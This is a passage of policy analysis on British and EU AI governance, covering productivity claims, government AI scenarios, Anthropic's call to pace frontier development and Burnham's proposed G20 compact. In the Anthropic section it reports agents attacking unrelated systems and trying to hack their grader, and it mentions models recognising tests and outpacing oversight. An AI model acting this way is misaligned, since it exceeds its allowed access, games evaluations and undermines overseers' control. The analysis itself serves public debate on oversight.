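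Companies also help to produce the evidence, and Parker complains that they are "mark(et)ing their own homework". For example, a widely repeated claim is that Copilot saves NHS staff 43 minutes a day. *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*, from Office Watch, a newsletter on Microsoft's office software, reports that the figure came from 86 self-selected case studies, in a report by a firm that sells Copilot installations. The figure helped to justify a deal worth about £120 million for 505,000 staff. Office Watch puts the real saving at 12 minutes.

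A purchase can be worthwhile even when the evidence for it is bad. The deal costs about £238 per person. If an hour of staff time is worth £25, Copilot breaks even once it has saved each person about 9.5 hours, or under three minutes per working day over a single year. Even a saving of 12 minutes a day would cover the cost several times over, provided staff used the time well. The 43-minute claim would do more damage if a finance minister used it to estimate savings on the NHS wage bill and planned to spend them.

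### How saved minutes fail to become money

The institute's research with social workers shows how hard that last step is. Social workers use AI to transcribe their meetings, and many thought it could give them more time with families. But they differed widely in how long they spent checking transcripts, and some managers suggested they might use any time saved to increase caseloads.

Suppose a council has 37 social workers who each work 37 hours a week, so one hour a week saved by each of them equals one full-time post. (All figures are invented.) A post costs £60,000 a year. In a survey, staff say that transcription saves them three hours a week each, and the council's consultants report a saving of three posts, or £180,000.

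Checking the transcripts takes an hour a week, which leaves a saving in staff time equal to two posts, or £120,000. After £30,000 for licences and training, that falls to £90,000. The council has not yet saved any money, because it still pays 37 salaries and now pays for software too. The time saved is spread across the 37 staff, at two hours a week each, and the council has to decide how to use it.

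| Use of the two hours | Change in yearly spending | Change in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Leave two posts empty and share out their cases | £90,000 less | None, if the estimate is right |
| Give everyone more cases | £30,000 more | About 6% more cases |
| Spend longer with families | £30,000 more | Better care, probably, but harder to measure |
| Let staff do less unpaid overtime | £30,000 more | Less stress, and perhaps fewer resignations |

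Only the first choice gives the Treasury money to spend, and it is risky. If the real saving is one hour, 35 people must do the work of 36. If the pressure makes two more of them resign each year, and each resignation costs £45,000 in recruitment and temporary cover, the £90,000 is gone. The other choices may be better for the public, and the second is a real gain in productivity, but they don't free up any money. The Tony Blair Institute partly recognised this when it left out professions that were short of staff.

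The same problem affects estimates that count tasks. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), a paper from the Alan Turing Institute, estimates that central government handles 143 million complex but repetitive transactions with the public each year, and considers 84% of them suitable for automation. If AI saved one minute on each of those, it would save 2 million hours a year, the work of about 1,200 full-time officials. At £60,000 per official, that time is worth about £72 million. Even with such a large automatable share, the value depends almost entirely on the minutes saved per transaction and on what happens to the officials.

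Deshmukh and Davies want researchers to report ranges instead of one headline figure, and to measure errors, service quality and fair access as well as time. They also want researchers to combine several methods and have workers review the results, and they warn against applying a result from one workplace to another. The council could follow this advice for far less than it would cost to cut two posts wrongly. It could give the tool to half its social workers at random, time their paperwork, check a sample of records for mistakes and count resignations a year later.

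### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to the institute's demand for evidence is that AI may improve faster than researchers can carefully study it. The Copilot trial ended in December 2024, the government published the results the following June, and the institute's briefing came out eleven months after that. By then companies were selling agents that could carry out whole tasks, which Copilot users in 2024 had to do step by step. A two-year study of today's agents would probably describe products that nobody buys any more. Meanwhile the public would wait longer for appointments and decisions. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that "the price of inaction may be higher" than the cost of its plans.

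Economists have some sympathy with this. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund staff, describes AI as a significant opportunity for a country with weak productivity growth, but says the gains depend on infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and open trade.

The objection to waiting for evidence is easy to overstate. Each month of delay would cost £3.75 billion if AI could save £45 billion a year, but that estimate is in dispute. Fast progress in AI also makes long contracts riskier, which is a reason to check the evidence before signing one.

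The institute wants departments to build measurement into AI projects from the start, which need not delay them. Its paper *Learn Fast and Build Things* also offers lessons for governments that want to move faster, as Say reports in *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services*. Poor measurement may itself slow adoption. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that governments' difficulty in measuring AI's impact contributes to "a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale".

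The demand for evidence is a good answer for decisions that a department can reverse, such as a one-year licence. It is less complete for training, staffing and data systems, which take years to change, because officials must guess what AI will be able to do by the time they finish. They can't learn this by measuring today's tools, and the institute offers little help because it doesn't forecast. Even a wide planning window would be more useful to them.

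### What the government took up

In its longer 2023 report, the institute says the government adopted several recommendations from its 2021 paper *Regulate to innovate*, including "domain-neutral statutory rules" for regulators to apply and new central functions to support them. The proposal did come before the policy, but in the same report the institute asks ministers to create a legal duty to follow the AI principles, so the rules evidently were not yet statutory.

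The government listened to views on the scope of AI safety but did not change its approach much. A UK government paper on frontier AI says that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it. This resembles the institute's view, but the idea is too common to show influence. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* credits outside groups in general with helping to "shape the conversation". The institute was not satisfied, and *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the institute's remark that many people had rejected the summit's focus as "overly narrow".

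Ministers did not give AISI the power to block models. In October 2026 they proposed an amendment that would let them inspect and test AI companies. This would provide some of the compulsory access that the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted since 2024. But the amendment is aimed at security incidents and would do little for a rejected job applicant.

Parliament has been more receptive. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on the government's digital plans. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". It found that people could not always get redress, and that powerful developers could pass liability on to the organisations using their systems. The institute's 2023 briefing had made all three points, but lawyers and campaigners had also been making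 them for years, and the committee can only make recommendations to the government.

The government's approach to productivity has moved closer to the institute's, but there is no clear evidence that the institute caused the change. The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) shows that officials were already assessing Copilot's effects and value for money a year before *Measuring up*. A month after the briefing, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) described a "test-and-learn" approach to AI projects, but the service had announced that approach the previous August. Ministers are also setting up an AI Economics Institute, modelled on the AI Security Institute, which could give them estimates that do not come from a supplier.

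## Policy Exchange's superintelligence report and the government's own scenarios

Two publications tried to give officials the longer-term view of AI that the Ada Lovelace Institute does not offer. In June 2025, Policy Exchange urged ministers to rebuild the state for superintelligence, whose arrival it treated as certain. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, described five scenarios for 2030 without estimating how likely each was.

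### Policy Exchange's plan

*Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025) came out two days before a Spending Review. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, argued that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures were not suited to the speed, scale and scope of technological change. He warned that Britain could fall behind economically and geopolitically without reform.

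Policy Exchange's summary refers to "the coming age of superintelligent technologies" but gives no year. Its only evidence about AI is a government trial, evidently the Copilot experiment, in which AI saved officials time. That result is almost no help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Without a date, nobody can check the claim, and officials can't use it to decide whether to act this year or in 2040.

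The proposals are more definite. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* lists the main ones:

- An Office for Superintelligence would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared the government is.
- A "superintelligence council", made up of an AI minister from each department, would produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans.
- Senior officials would have to take AI training, and people who wanted a career in advanced technology would get their own programmes.

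The new office is modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances. The OBR has authority partly because government borrowing has an agreed definition and official statistics later show how wrong each forecast was. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, so forecasts of its arrival would be hard to score. Preparedness is easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a department has a plan, has rehearsed it and has trained its staff, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

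De Minckwitz's central claim was that "incrementalism is no longer enough". Tony Blair and William Hague had written much the same two years earlier. Hague backed both papers, so the similarity probably reflects his long-held view rather than two think tanks reaching the same conclusion separately.

The claim is right if AI changes faster than departments normally reform. The following February, The Spectator Australia (2026) carried a similar criticism, that a government which really expected AGI "would be treating it like a national emergency". But it also reported an audit finding that ministers had delivered 75% of Matt Clifford's AI action plan in about a year. De Minckwitz said he was building on Clifford's recommendations, which are a fair example of incremental reform that worked. Some of de Minckwitz's own proposals, such as the training courses, are also incremental.

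### Building the scenarios

The Government Office for Science began consulting experts in April 2023, according to the UK government's October 2023 paper on frontier AI. Blair and Hague recommended scenario planning two months later, so they are unlikely to have prompted the work. The team had to hurry to finish for the Bletchley Park summit in November. Its report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025, six weeks before de Minckwitz's report.

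The team started with five important uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. It described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those whose outcomes contradicted each other, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project. A research company also showed the scenarios to members of the public, who put safety above capability and found AI's risks easier to imagine than its benefits.

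The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that officials can add their own and see what changes. This makes them useful for testing plans but gloomier than a realistic future. The team thought it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) used the same method with new evidence. The AI Security Institute and the technology department helped write it. Reviewers had objected that the earlier version did not separate how widely people use AI from its effect on their jobs, so the team made job losses a sixth uncertainty. The team scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios still rests heavily on expert judgement.

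The team also replaced the "AI Disappoints" scenario with "Slow Burn", because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It merged two dangerous scenarios into one, "Take-Off", and added "Augmented Growth", in which most things go fairly well. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario.

The average capability score fell from 3.6 in the 2023 set to 2.6 in the 2026 set, which could easily mislead readers. The 2026 scores are relative to the AI of the time, which had improved enormously since 2023. Even a score of 1 describes systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

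### Five versions of 2030

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Speed of adoption | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Like electricity in the early 20th century | Losses mainly in junior, routine roles |
| Open Frontier | The same, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best | Like the internet in the early 21st century | Heavy layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
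| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Unemployment stable |
| Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Faster than any earlier technology | Unemployment at recession levels |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Also without precedent | Unemployment above recession levels |

The team advised policymakers not to "over-fixate on the threshold of 'AGI'", because people disagree on its definition and AI could transform society before reaching it. Its glossary, however, defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. The team also quotes a stricter definition, the ability to do any cognitive task that a human can, from a paper co-written by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Only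 the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting this definition.

The team chose the five scenarios for variety, so the appearance of AGI in three of them does not imply a 60% chance. It wrote that AGI might come well after 2030 if current methods have fundamental limits, or before 2030 if developers can scale and improve those methods quickly enough. Still, a busy minister who sees AGI in most of the official scenarios may well conclude that the government expects it.

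The set also contains some ordinary forecasts. The team states that AI's capabilities "will continue to increase", and no scenario has them stay at the 2026 level. That assumption is reasonable but could prove wrong.

The five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and who controls it. That April, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre said they expected breakthroughs to come from combining techniques and from specialised models, as well as from making models bigger (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). A government that prepared only for faster or slower versions of today's chatbots could miss such an advance. The scenario team touches on this in its outlook for Slow Burn, where new designs might surprise institutions after 2030.

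### The length of tasks

The 2026 report draws on evidence from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates how long software tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The scenario team reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Going from four minutes to twelve hours in 23 months is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings, one every three months. Yet the team also writes that the length doubles about every seven months "across many domains", which would have turned four minutes into only about 40. Progress may have sped up, or the March 2024 figure may be an unusually low starting point. Estimates for long tasks are also less precise, because few tests take a person that long.

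In the two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI completes tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or more. A working month is about 160 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. If the trend held, models would reach month-long software tasks in early 2027 at the faster doubling rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take a person days. METR's 12-hour figure is already equal to one and a half working days, and the team cites early signs that models can do some coding tasks that take weeks. The slow scenarios therefore leave little room for AI to take on longer software tasks, and most of the improvement would have to be in reliability. These scenarios could look out of date well before 2030.

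The Government Office for Science warns against reading too much into METR's figures. They are much better evidence about software companies than about most of government, because a computer can check whether a program works, but nobody can check as easily whether a negotiation or a child-protection decision went well. When a model fails half the time, someone also has to find the failures.

At least one of the team's other estimates may be out of date. The team says that the performance of the largest groups of AI chips doubles every ten months and that by 2028 they could be up to 20 times more powerful than today's. From June 2026 to the end of 2028 is 30 months, enough for three doublings, or eightfold growth. Growth of 20 times fits a starting point in spring 2025.

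### A ten-year workforce plan

Suppose an agency employs 10,000 caseworkers and must write a workforce plan for 2026 to 2036. (All the figures for this agency are invented.)

Under Policy Exchange's proposals, the department's AI minister would sit on the superintelligence council, which would write ten-year plans and keep revising them. The agency's senior managers would have had AI training, and the Office for Superintelligence would audit the agency's preparations. The proposals establish who is responsible but not how many caseworkers to recruit, and a manager who took "superintelligence" literally would recruit very few.

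The scenario team would want the manager to test the plan against all five futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes six steps for departments, including asking where a plan fails and what to measure to tell which future is coming.

Suppose the agency would need 9,500 caseworkers in 2030 under the Slow Burn scenario but only 4,000 under Transformation Economy, and that about 6% of caseworkers leave each year. Each surplus caseworker would cost £40,000 in redundancy pay, and each missing one would cost £100,000 in temporary staff and delays.

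| Recruitment plan | Staff in 2030 | Cost under Slow Burn | Cost under Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone who leaves | 10,000 | £20 million | £240 million |
| Replace half | 8,850 | £65 million | £194 million |
| Replace nobody | 7,800 | £170 million | £152 million |

No plan is best in both futures. If these were the only two possibilities, replacing everyone would have the lowest expected cost if the probability of Transformation Economy were below about 50%. Replacing half would be best between about 50% and 70%, and a complete freeze would be best above that. The manager therefore needs a probability, which the scenario team does not supply. Without one, managers will use their own hunches, and different departments may plan for different futures without saying so.

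The scenarios help the manager look for choices that would work in all of them. The agency could hire on two-year contracts, train caseworkers for face-to-face work that AI is slow to take over, and record each quarter what share of cases AI closes without a correction. If that share rises, the agency would have a reason to cut recruitment before 2030.

*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), identifies twenty policy options for governments that perform well in all five of CFG's own scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

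A good forecast would be more useful to the manager than the scenarios, because the manager could use it directly to work out how many recruits to take on. It could also be checked, whereas scenarios can hardly be wrong, especially when the scenario team expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Policy Exchange's proposed office could fill the gap by publishing a probability for each official scenario every year and recording how those estimates change. The manager would still have little to go on for the years after 2030, since the scenario team offers only short outlooks to 2040.

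### Who took part, and who has used them

The Government Office for Science thanks sixteen outside experts for reviewing or advising on the 2026 scenarios. Five came from think tanks or policy research centres, including Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Rhea Subramanya of the Tony Blair Institute. Eight were academics. Legg was the only one from a leading developer of frontier models.

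The reference list includes an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of public attitudes and an OECD paper, with Hobbs as lead author, on AI's possible paths to 2030. Policy Exchange is not listed among the advisers or the references.

This is better evidence of access than most think tanks can offer, but it doesn't show who changed what. The team attributes only one revision to its reviewers, a slightly different set of uncertainties, and doesn't name any individual. Thirteen government bodies also took part in the workshops and may have had more influence.

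The team says that departments have used the scenarios widely since 2023, but describes only one case in detail. The health department adapted them to test its strategies, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off but dropped the two slow scenarios, because it reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and what mattered was how the health service would use it.

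The department removed the scenarios in which AI progress slows, which undid part of the method and effectively turned the scenarios back into a forecast. A hospital that trains fewer radiologists because it expects excellent AI is in most trouble if progress slows, so the removed scenarios were the ones that would have exposed the mistake. The published account also does not mention any decision that the exercise changed.

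Policy Exchange gained influence more through personal connections. City AM reports that Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, and Oliver Dowden, the former deputy prime minister, endorsed de Minckwitz's report. De Minckwitz had been Dowden's chief of staff, according to his Policy Exchange staff profile. The most important endorsement came from Kanishka Narayan, then a backbench Labour MP, who later became AI minister and joined Andy Burnham's Cabinet.

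Narayan's promotion put a supporter of the report in charge of AI policy, though one AI minister in the Cabinet is a much smaller change than one in every department. His view of superintelligence has also changed in an odd way. At Labour's conference in September 2026, Breese reports, he said that Britain had in effect already banned it, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Neither obstacle would stop an American company from building superintelligence and selling it to British customers, and de Minckwitz had wanted the state to prepare for it wherever it was built.

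## Chatham House and the British call to keep humans in control of AI

Policy Exchange and the government's scenario team wanted Britain to prepare for AI that other countries might build. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, is more concerned with whether governments can agree on how companies build AI. In 2023 it warned officials against careless assumptions about AI. By December 2026 it was offering advice to a prime minister who feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

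### Four assumptions in 2023

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Chatham House published *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a research paper by Arthur Holland Michel. He questioned four beliefs that were common in AI policy:

- **AI is intelligent.** The word encourages officials to expect human judgement from software that can fail in ways no person would.
- **Better AI needs more data.** Collecting data has a cost in privacy, and a small, well-chosen set may be more useful than a huge one.
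- **Countries are in a race to develop AI.** Research crosses borders, and a government that thinks it is racing may neglect safety.
- **AI can be ethical.** The people who build and use a system remain responsible for what it does.

The first objection has held up worst. It is still sensible to be careful with the word "intelligent", but an official who therefore expected little of AI would have been badly prepared for 2026. The objection to talk of a race has held up better, and it came up again when Chatham House had to respond to a warning from Anthropic.

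### Anthropic's warning

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but two developments changed his mind.

One was the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group, equally out of line with its makers' wishes, could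 take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That puts the danger between March and September 2027. The claim is about one kind of harm, so it is more useful to a security official than a date for AGI would be. But Amodei wrote only that such a group "could" be capable of this, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong.

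He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
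3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that each side is complying.

Companies would keep training models under this plan but spend longer making each one safe. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### Taking the warning seriously, with two conditions

Krasodomski (2026) responded for Chatham House the same month in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, arguing that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as "cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing".

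There are good reasons to take it seriously. METR had investigated the incident, so governments did not have to rely on Amodei's account. Anthropic had also accepted a real inconvenience by promising to let outsiders watch its work, whether or not its competitors did the same.

The worry about entrenchment applies mainly to the second step. If the leading American companies agree on how fast anyone may advance, they also decide how quickly a competitor may catch up. Amodei wrote that companies could pace their work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may reassure Washington, but governments in London or Brussels already depend on a few American suppliers and might not want to make that dependence permanent. It would help if governments set the limits themselves and based them on a model's abilities, so that a newcomer could still freely improve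 a weaker model.

If the United States and its allies settle the limits first and then ask China to accept them, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the real purpose is to keep China behind. Amodei included authoritarian governments in his plan, so he was not arguing for a race. But the plan also promises to preserve the United States' lead, which makes it hard to persuade China to accept it.

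### What Burnham told MPs

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of the MPs who chair House of Commons committees, that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He gave no date but said this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months".

Burnham's main evidence was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the directors of the government's testing body had sent him the day before. He read out two passages, which appear in the transcript that the Labour MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also wrote that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability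 to oversee and control them". They called both the extent of self-improvement and this conclusion "highly uncertain".

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The methods may still work on those systems, but a method that has worked on every model tested so far can fail on a more capable one, for example if the newer model recognises that it is being tested.

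Prime Minister Burnham's office was less careful in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Some people, including Amodei, had expected roughly this pace.

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the number may still be small, and victims may have become better at noticing when attackers used AI. One recent target was the Department for Work and Pensions, where the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI had helped, though the investigation was not finished. These attacks are evidence that people are misusing AI, but weak evidence about whether AI is close to building its own successors.

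Burnham relied partly on the AI companies for that. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman. He told MPs that "even they are becoming worried". The AI Security Institute was more independent, but it too probably depends on the companies to learn how much AI is speeding up their internal research, so the two sources confirm each other less than they seem to.

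### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, starting from four principles that each leave much to negotiate.

| Principle | What Burnham proposed | What negotiators would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How a developer would prove this before releasing a model |
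| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and what companies may keep secret |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check that developers are managing the risks | Who appoints and pays the experts, and whether they can stop a release |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it from bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether anyone may publish a model for download |

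The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

Secrecy is already a problem. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have sound security reasons for redacting evidence, but then someone outside it needs to see the full version.

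The fourth principle could also conflict with Chatham House's advice on entrenchment. Burnham wanted developers to concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". A company can do this most easily by keeping a model on its own servers and choosing its customers, which suits large companies that already sell access this way. Smaller developers that build on downloadable models would lose out.

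None of the four principles limits the speed of development. Burnham accepted much of Amodei's account of the danger but left out his main remedy. If capabilities advance faster than oversight, as the AI Security Institute fears they might, governments would learn from good reporting that they were falling behind, but they would have no more time to catch up. The compact may also come too late for the danger Amodei described, since G20 leaders usually meet near the end of the year and his window closes in September.

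### International principles before a British bill

Labour promised binding rules on AI before the 2024 election. These would have been a real change, because earlier ministers had avoided regulating how companies develop AI, as the Centre for the Governance of AI describes in *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement on safeguards first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

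This order is defensible because British law has little power over a model that a company trains in California, and a bill passed in a hurry might clash with whatever the G20 later agrees. But G20 agreements depend on consensus and are not legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws. Parliament could apply two of the principles without waiting, by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to report serious incidents and admit independent experts. Google DeepMind, one of the companies Burnham consulted, has its headquarters in London. The government would also be more convincing when asking other countries to accept outside checks if British law already required them.

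Some developers may not oppose a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation in November. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that Labour's promise relied heavily on abilities that were hypothetical in 2024, and that those abilities now exist.

For now, Burnham is asking companies to be open and offering to have the AI Security Institute evaluate their models. He is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is narrower than the emergency powers over AI companies that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants. It does not yet cover government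 services, though the attack Burnham cited was on a government department, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

### Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) supported Britain using the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but warned that it "needs the US and China on board". Nearly all the companies that might build self-improving AI are in those two countries, so an agreement without them would mostly bind the companies' customers.

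How soon China must join depends on what the agreement requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and both produce a new generation of models every six months. If outside checks add one month to each American generation and China does nothing similar, the lead lasts for eight generations, or nearly five years. If pacing adds three months to each generation, the lead is gone in two years. On these figures, Washington could accept Burnham's independent checks for some time without China, but would probably refuse to slow down much unless China did too. Self-improving AI would make this harder, because a small lead might quickly become a large one and neither side would want to wait.

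American policy is also difficult to predict. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a move towards "ad hoc government control". An executive order on 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety tests before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Three days later, a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. An administration this changeable might sign a compact and soon lose interest in it. The executive order does suggest that Washington will tolerate testing before release, which is a start for Burnham's third principle. Burnham told MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from President Trump.

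Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026, had also urged Britain to work with less powerful countries and help them cooperate. These countries cannot replace the United States and China, but they could share testing and set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries fits that idea.

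Chatham House had been more pessimistic in March, when Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. They blamed geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies, and recommended ways to prepare for a crisis. Burnham is trying to get an agreement before one happens. If the paper is right, the G20 may produce only general principles in 2027. Those could still be valuable if the AI Security Institute turns them into detailed standards, because governments in an emergency tend to adopt whatever is ready.

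### Who shaped the speech

Burnham told MPs that his intervention came from the AI Security Institute, from conversations with AI companies and from other national leaders. His office's statement credits the institute and the companies but doesn't mention a think tank.

Chatham House published its September and October articles before the speech and its December article after it. Earlier publication meets only the weakest test of influence, and the idea that humans should stay in control of AI is far too common to trace to anyone.

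Amodei has a better claim to credit, at least for one detail. Burnham said that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which is close to the first step of Amodei's September plan, and the two men had spoken that weekend. The written principles omit this detail. Amodei acknowledged that bank supervisors already work this way, so Burnham could have got the idea from officials. Byrne also has a claim. He pointed out that the principles echoed a report on AI safety that his committee had published two weeks earlier.

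Burnham also mentioned earlier work at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire that hosts private policy conferences, and a session that would follow at the palace. Officials, executives and think-tank researchers often meet at such events, so a guest list from Ditchley might show more about where the speech came from than the published articles do.

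## Policy institutes and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Britain was still delaying its AI bill in December 2026, but the European Union already had binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires those companies to manage the risk of serious, large-scale harm. The Act identifies the models that need most attention largely by how much compute was used to train them, and it gives no date for AGI.

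The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose AI. Software for sorting job applicants or marking exams, for example, would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. But some AI has no single intended use. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* explains that systems such as ChatGPT work in many contexts and that people find new uses for them every day. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting such systems into the draft to putting a square peg into a round hole.

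### Who answers for a flaw in the model

Under the 2021 draft, a Belgian start-up that built an essay-marking tool on an American company's language model would have had to show that the tool was accurate and its training data suitable, even though only the American company had the data. If the model gave lower marks to pupils with foreign names, the start-up would have been responsible for a fault it could not detect or fix.

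The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, took up this problem early through its Brussels staff. It published its first response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. According to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI wanted developers to assess the risks of all of a system's intended uses. FLI gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims with violence.

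FLI argued more fully in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that one flaw in a widely used model could spread to hundreds of products, and that the developer was best placed to find it. FLI therefore wanted developers to look for foreseeable misuse, give their customers safety information and pass an outside assessment before selling a system. Borrowing from the Dutch group ALLAI, it also argued that leaving all this work to European start-ups could cut them off from the best models.

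The paper does not mention AGI. The closest it comes to a forecast is a remark that progress in AI can be very rapid. FLI may have left out its larger worries for tactical reasons, but the argument does not depend on them, which made it easier for FLI to find allies.

A technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). In October 2022, ten groups, including the digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on developers in a letter that FLI published. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their view that each company's responsibility should match its control and resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote an explainer on accountability in AI supply chains, which FLI later cited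 when it proposed that businesses report a model's failures to its developer.

Critics of the industry wanted the same coverage but distrusted talk of future AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief with Timnit Gebru and other researchers. According to the institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, more than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decisions, argued that these models had already caused wide-ranging harm, which the businesses using them could not effectively prevent. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, warned against "being distracted by hype".

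### Arguments from stronger AI

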